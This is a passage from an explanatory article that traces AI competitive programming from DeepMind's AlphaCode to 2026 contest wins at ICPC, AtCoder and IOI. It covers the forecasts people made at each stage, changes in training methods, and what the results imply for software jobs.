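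The calculation also assumes that nobody can check a program until all of it is finished. If a programmer divided the 200 lines into ten parts, each with its own tests, AlphaCode would need 10 million samples, a million for each part. But somebody would have to divide up the problem and write those tests, so Davis's point about examples would still apply.

Most importantly, the chance of getting a line right is not fixed. DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter model solved almost as many problems with 10,000 samples each as its one-billion-parameter model did with a million, so it needed about a hundredth as many. Under Davis's own assumption, even modest gains per line make an enormous difference to long programs:

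| Chance that each line is right | Samples for 20 lines | Samples for 200 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 million | 10^60 |
| 90% | 8 | 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 1.2 | 7 |

The extrapolation did not hold for later systems. AI now routinely writes programs much longer than 200 lines, and *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system that tests and revises its own programs outscored the best human at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics.

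## What did AlphaCode mean for forecasts of AI progress, and what happened next?

Li and colleagues ended their list of possible harms with two sentences headed "Advanced AI risks". They wrote that coding ability could eventually lead to "systems that can recursively write and improve themselves", and that AI could then advance rapidly. They did not say how likely this was, when it might happen or whether AlphaCode had brought it closer.

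A user in the Codeforces discussion under Una_Shem's post said that for improvement to run away, an AI that writes new AIs, which write further AIs, would need an "r-value" greater than 1. In an epidemic, r is the number of people each infected person infects. For AI, it could mean the size of each improvement relative to the one before. If r is 0.5, improvements of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on never add up to more than 2. If r is 1.5, each improvement is 50% larger than the last, and the total grows without limit. The user saw a decent chance of AI surpassing people in every domain of interest within 50 years. AlphaCode provided little evidence about r, because it wrote short contest programs and played no part in designing its successor.

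### Forecasts in 2022

On a forum for people concerned about AI risk, readers tried to work out how much AlphaCode should change their timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. One participant, pressed for a number, guessed that it had shortened their own by between a few months and a year. They had no explicit date and thought their timelines had been longer than those of most people on the forum. They also thought AlphaCode was not much more impressive than Codex in the kinds of problems it solved, and doubted that doubling all its resources would improve its results by even 50%.

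Their main reason was that the percentage of problems solved rose so slowly with extra samples. They proposed a rough formula in which this percentage is C × log(k), where k is the number of samples and C is a constant. AlphaCode solved about 32% of problems with 100,000 samples. Since the base-10 logarithm of 100,000 is 5, C is about 6.4, and solving every problem would take about 4 × 10^15 samples. If C were 20, 100,000 samples would be enough. The participant said they would be scared, or even terrified, if one or two innovations raised C to 10 or 20. Like Davis's extrapolation, the argument did not cover how quickly the models themselves would improve.

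Participants also disagreed about whether AlphaCode fitted Paul Christiano's or Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects fairly continuous progress through many incremental improvements. Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thinks a few insights could produce a sudden jump. AlphaCode combined many changes to training, model design and selection, and Li and colleagues report that a version without their modifications performed about as well as Codex. One participant thought this supported Christiano's view and said that a single change with the same effect would have supported Yudkowsky's. Another objected that surprisingly fast progress supported Yudkowsky's view, and someone replied that Christiano also thought progress could be fast. A participant then suggested dropping both names and using more specific terms,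 which was sensible because the two pictures differ most about AI far more capable than AlphaCode.

The discussion also mentioned a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about whether training on ordinary language would keep helping models program. Li and colleagues had found that pre-training on GitHub code worked better than pre-training on a much larger collection of general text. The person who posed the question took this as strong evidence that ordinary language would stop helping. Another participant replied that DeepMind had not tested the two kinds of data together, and that starting from an existing language model could still save a lot of computing power. The reply has held up better, because general-purpose models later overtook AlphaCode's approach.

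Codeforces users made bolder forecasts. Many asked whether an AI would ever beat Gennady Korotkevich of Belarus, the site's best-known competitor, who uses the name "tourist". One answered, "Of course not, at least not in our century." Another, whose comment received 273 net upvotes, doubted that AI would consistently solve much harder problems within about 20 years. This user thought it might solve some hard ones, since problems are sometimes hard only because they require a lot of code. Others recalled that people had expected AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, to lose to the champion Lee Sedol, whom it beat in 2016.

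### AlphaCode 2

In December 2023, DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2, which used models based on Gemini Pro, one of Google's general-purpose language models. According to The Decoder's *AlphaCode 2 is the hidden champion of Google's Gemini project*, DeepMind tested it on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests with more than 8,000 participants each. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and DeepMind estimated that it did better than 85% of entrants on average. In its two best contests, it beat more than 99.5%.

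AlphaCode 2 still chose its submissions from up to a million samples per problem, but a second model scored the programs in the largest clusters to pick the best from each. According to DeepMind's technical report, AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match the original system with a million. In the forum participant's formula, solving 25% of the problems with 100 samples gives a C of about 12, compared with about 4 for the original on the same problems. By that measure, the innovation that the participant had said would scare them came in less than two years. But at a million samples AlphaCode 2's C was only about 7, so C was not really a constant.

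Chilli, a Codeforces user, found the accounts DeepMind had used and used their submissions to estimate AlphaCode 2's rating at about 1650. That is some 400 points above the original AlphaCode and near the bottom of the site's "expert" rank. DeepMind had placed AlphaCode 2 between "expert" and the next rank up, "candidate master", which starts at 1900. Another user doubted that a system allowed ten attempts per problem could beat 85% of entrants once penalties for wrong submissions were counted.

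Chilli was also somewhat concerned that test problems or their solutions had leaked into the training data, which would let a model recall an answer instead of working it out. Rémi Leblond, who had worked on both systems, responded publicly. Chilli then took the results at face value when estimating the rating, so the estimate of 1650 does not correct for any leak. The dispute matters less now because later systems have competed on new problems at the same time as people. Even an admirer of AlphaCode 2 wrote at the time that it did not suggest AI was about to solve competitive programming.

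### From the middle of the field to first place

In 2024, an OpenAI system placed in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students, and narrowly missed a bronze medal. A year later, it reached the 98th percentile, behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The Decoder reported both results in *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

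The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for teams of university students. At its 2025 World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the normal five hours, while the best human team solved 11. An official judge assessed OpenAI's submissions in parallel with the human entries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5, which was already publicly available, produced 11 of the solutions, and an experimental model solved the last problem on its ninth submission. An OpenAI researcher told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that the system could run code but had no internet access, and Willison added the reply to his post on the contest.

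Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Willison (2025) quotes Google as saying that the model competed live online under the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the students. This is better evidence than AlphaCode's simulated entries, because nobody had to estimate afterwards when each program would have been ready.

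Korotkevich stayed ahead of AI a little longer. In a Codeforces thread started by jonathanirvings about the ICPC results, someone offered to bet 100 dollars that within a year AI would beat him in three out of ten top-division rounds, and the offer received 14 net downvotes. In *Thanks to Tourist for defending Humans (probably for the last time!)*, deepswirl (2025) wrote that Korotkevich won Meta's Hacker Cup that December with 71 points, while the winner of its separate AI track scored 70.

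It probably was the last time. In 2026, the Japanese contest site AtCoder invited an OpenAI system to play an exhibition match against the 12 finalists of its World Tour Finals, which OpenAI sponsored. AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* lists Korotkevich as the top-ranked finalist. The second-ranked, ksun48, said his aim for the contest was to "lose gracefully to LLMs" (large language models).

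The five problems were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*. OpenAI's system solved them all, scoring the maximum of 8,300. The best human score was 4,300, by a Chinese competitor whose username, "tour1st", is similar to Korotkevich's. Korotkevich also finished behind the system, less than five years after the forecast that this would not happen this century.

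After two hours, the system had failed several times on the contest's two hardest problems, and it solved the first of them only after about three hours. Przemysław Dębiak, a competitor known as Psyho, explained that AtCoder's problems in this division require a lot of thought but relatively little code. The sceptical Codeforces user had expected AI to do better on problems that need less thought and more code.

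Ginsburg reports that an AI system specialised for programming contests scored 535.4 out of 600 at IOI 2026 in August. It worked under the same time limit, internet restrictions and submission limits as the students. The top student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

### What changed in the method

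AlphaCode learned mainly by imitating people's programs and did not learn from its own attempts at new problems. Developers of later models used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem, receives a reward if its answer is right, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. Contest problems suit this method because a computer can test each program and assign the reward automatically. The models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so training can reward useful habits such as checking a special case or abandoning a bad idea.

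OpenAI compared the old and new approaches in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its system for IOI 2024 used a reasoning model but still depended on a selection process much like AlphaCode's. It generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, clustered them and ranked them by rules researchers had designed for the contest. A later model, o3, reached a gold-medal score on the same problems without those rules. OpenAI estimated o3's Codeforces rating at 2724, compared with 1673 for its earlier model o1.

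Some of the testing that DeepMind had built around AlphaCode now happened inside o3's reasoning. OpenAI found that o3 sometimes wrote a simple, slow program that was sure to be right and compared its output with a faster program's. AlphaCode could check its programs only against the example tests and each other.

In November 2026, for example, an informal test gave three current models a problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved in a top-division Codeforces round five days earlier, according to 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), a Chinese news article. In the problem, two players have pieces of various sizes and take turns using one to knock out an opponent's piece of the same size or smaller, losing their own if the sizes are equal. The task is to work out who wins if both play perfectly. With many pieces, there are too many possible games to check.

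GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5. Both found that the player whose biggest piece is larger wins, and that if the biggest pieces are equal, the player with more pieces of that size wins. Only a tie on both counts needs further analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 returned a command to write and run a slow checking program, but it could not run the command because the testers had turned off its tools.

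The two finished programs agreed with an exhaustive search on 10,000 small cases and with each other on six large ones. The testers did not submit them to Codeforces, so either program could still be too slow or wrong on a large case. The human winner took almost 110 minutes but also had six other problems to work on. Still, AlphaCode could not have solved a problem like this with any realistic number of samples.

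Sampling and selection remained useful alongside reinforcement learning, though. Ginsburg trained a model with 30 billion parameters, fewer than AlphaCode's largest model, on 22,000 selected problems. Its score on the IOI 2025 problems rose from 130 to 291 after training that included reinforcement learning. The score rose again to 468, above the gold-medal threshold, when the model repeatedly generated, tested and revised different programs. Slightly more than half of the total gain came from this procedure. AlphaCode also generated and tested programs, but it discarded the ones that failed instead of using the failures to guide revisions.

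The larger model behind the IOI 2026 result had no reinforcement learning in this specialised training. Ginsburg trained it on examples of reasoning that other models had written. It may have picked up habits that those models had gained from reinforcement learning, but its developers did not need to repeat that step. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's AtCoder system also had a small program around the model that let it spend more computing power on each problem. Seven hours for that system is not equivalent to seven hours for a person. The same difficulty affected AlphaCode's placing.

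### Did contest skill carry over to software work?

Models that got better at contests also got better at some real programming tasks. In the same 2025 paper, OpenAI tested its models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems that users had reported in real open-source software. To solve one, a model must find and change the right code in an existing project so that it passes the project's tests. From o1 to o3, the estimated Codeforces rating rose by about 1,050 points, and the share of these problems solved rose from 48.9% to 71.7%.

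o3 also had much more training overall, so the comparison does not show that contest practice caused the improvement. The software tasks resembled contest problems in ways that helped the models, because someone had already described what was wrong and tests could check whether the program now worked. Passing those tests is weak evidence that another programmer could maintain the code.

AtCoder's heuristic contests are closer to some industrial work. Competitors try to get the highest score they can on an open-ended problem with no known perfect answer. An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour contest against 804 people, with a method that outperformed the one the organisers had intended. OpenAI's system also won the heuristic division at the 2026 World Tour Finals, a year after Dębiak had narrowly beaten its predecessor. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top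 human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Dębiak's guess that people would need at least a few more days to match its score. A company with a hard scheduling problem could use this skill directly if it could first define exactly what counts as a good schedule.

After the ICPC, Google DeepMind (2025) made the broader claim that its gold-level result had "immediate, practical consequences for software development". It noted that the best AI and human solutions together covered all 12 problems, and took this as a sign that AI could complement human experts. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's system had solved all 12 without human solutions, and neither result tested how well people and AI work together.

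Li and colleagues had been more careful about jobs in 2022. Like James Shore, they pointed out that writing code is only part of the job, which they thought would soften any fall in demand for programmers. A user in Una_Shem's thread predicted that once AI reached a rating of 2000, it would destroy all opportunities for average coders, and only very highly rated people would still have work, looking after the AI systems.

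By OpenAI's estimate, o3 passed that rating by more than 700 points in early 2025. In 2026, Understanding AI said that people had probably lost their last realistic chance of winning such contests, but that human programmers were not obsolete, "at least not yet". The user had mistakenly treated a contest rating as a measure of a programmer's whole job. By 2026, Korotkevich had taken a job as a software engineer at Cognition, a company that builds AI software engineers.
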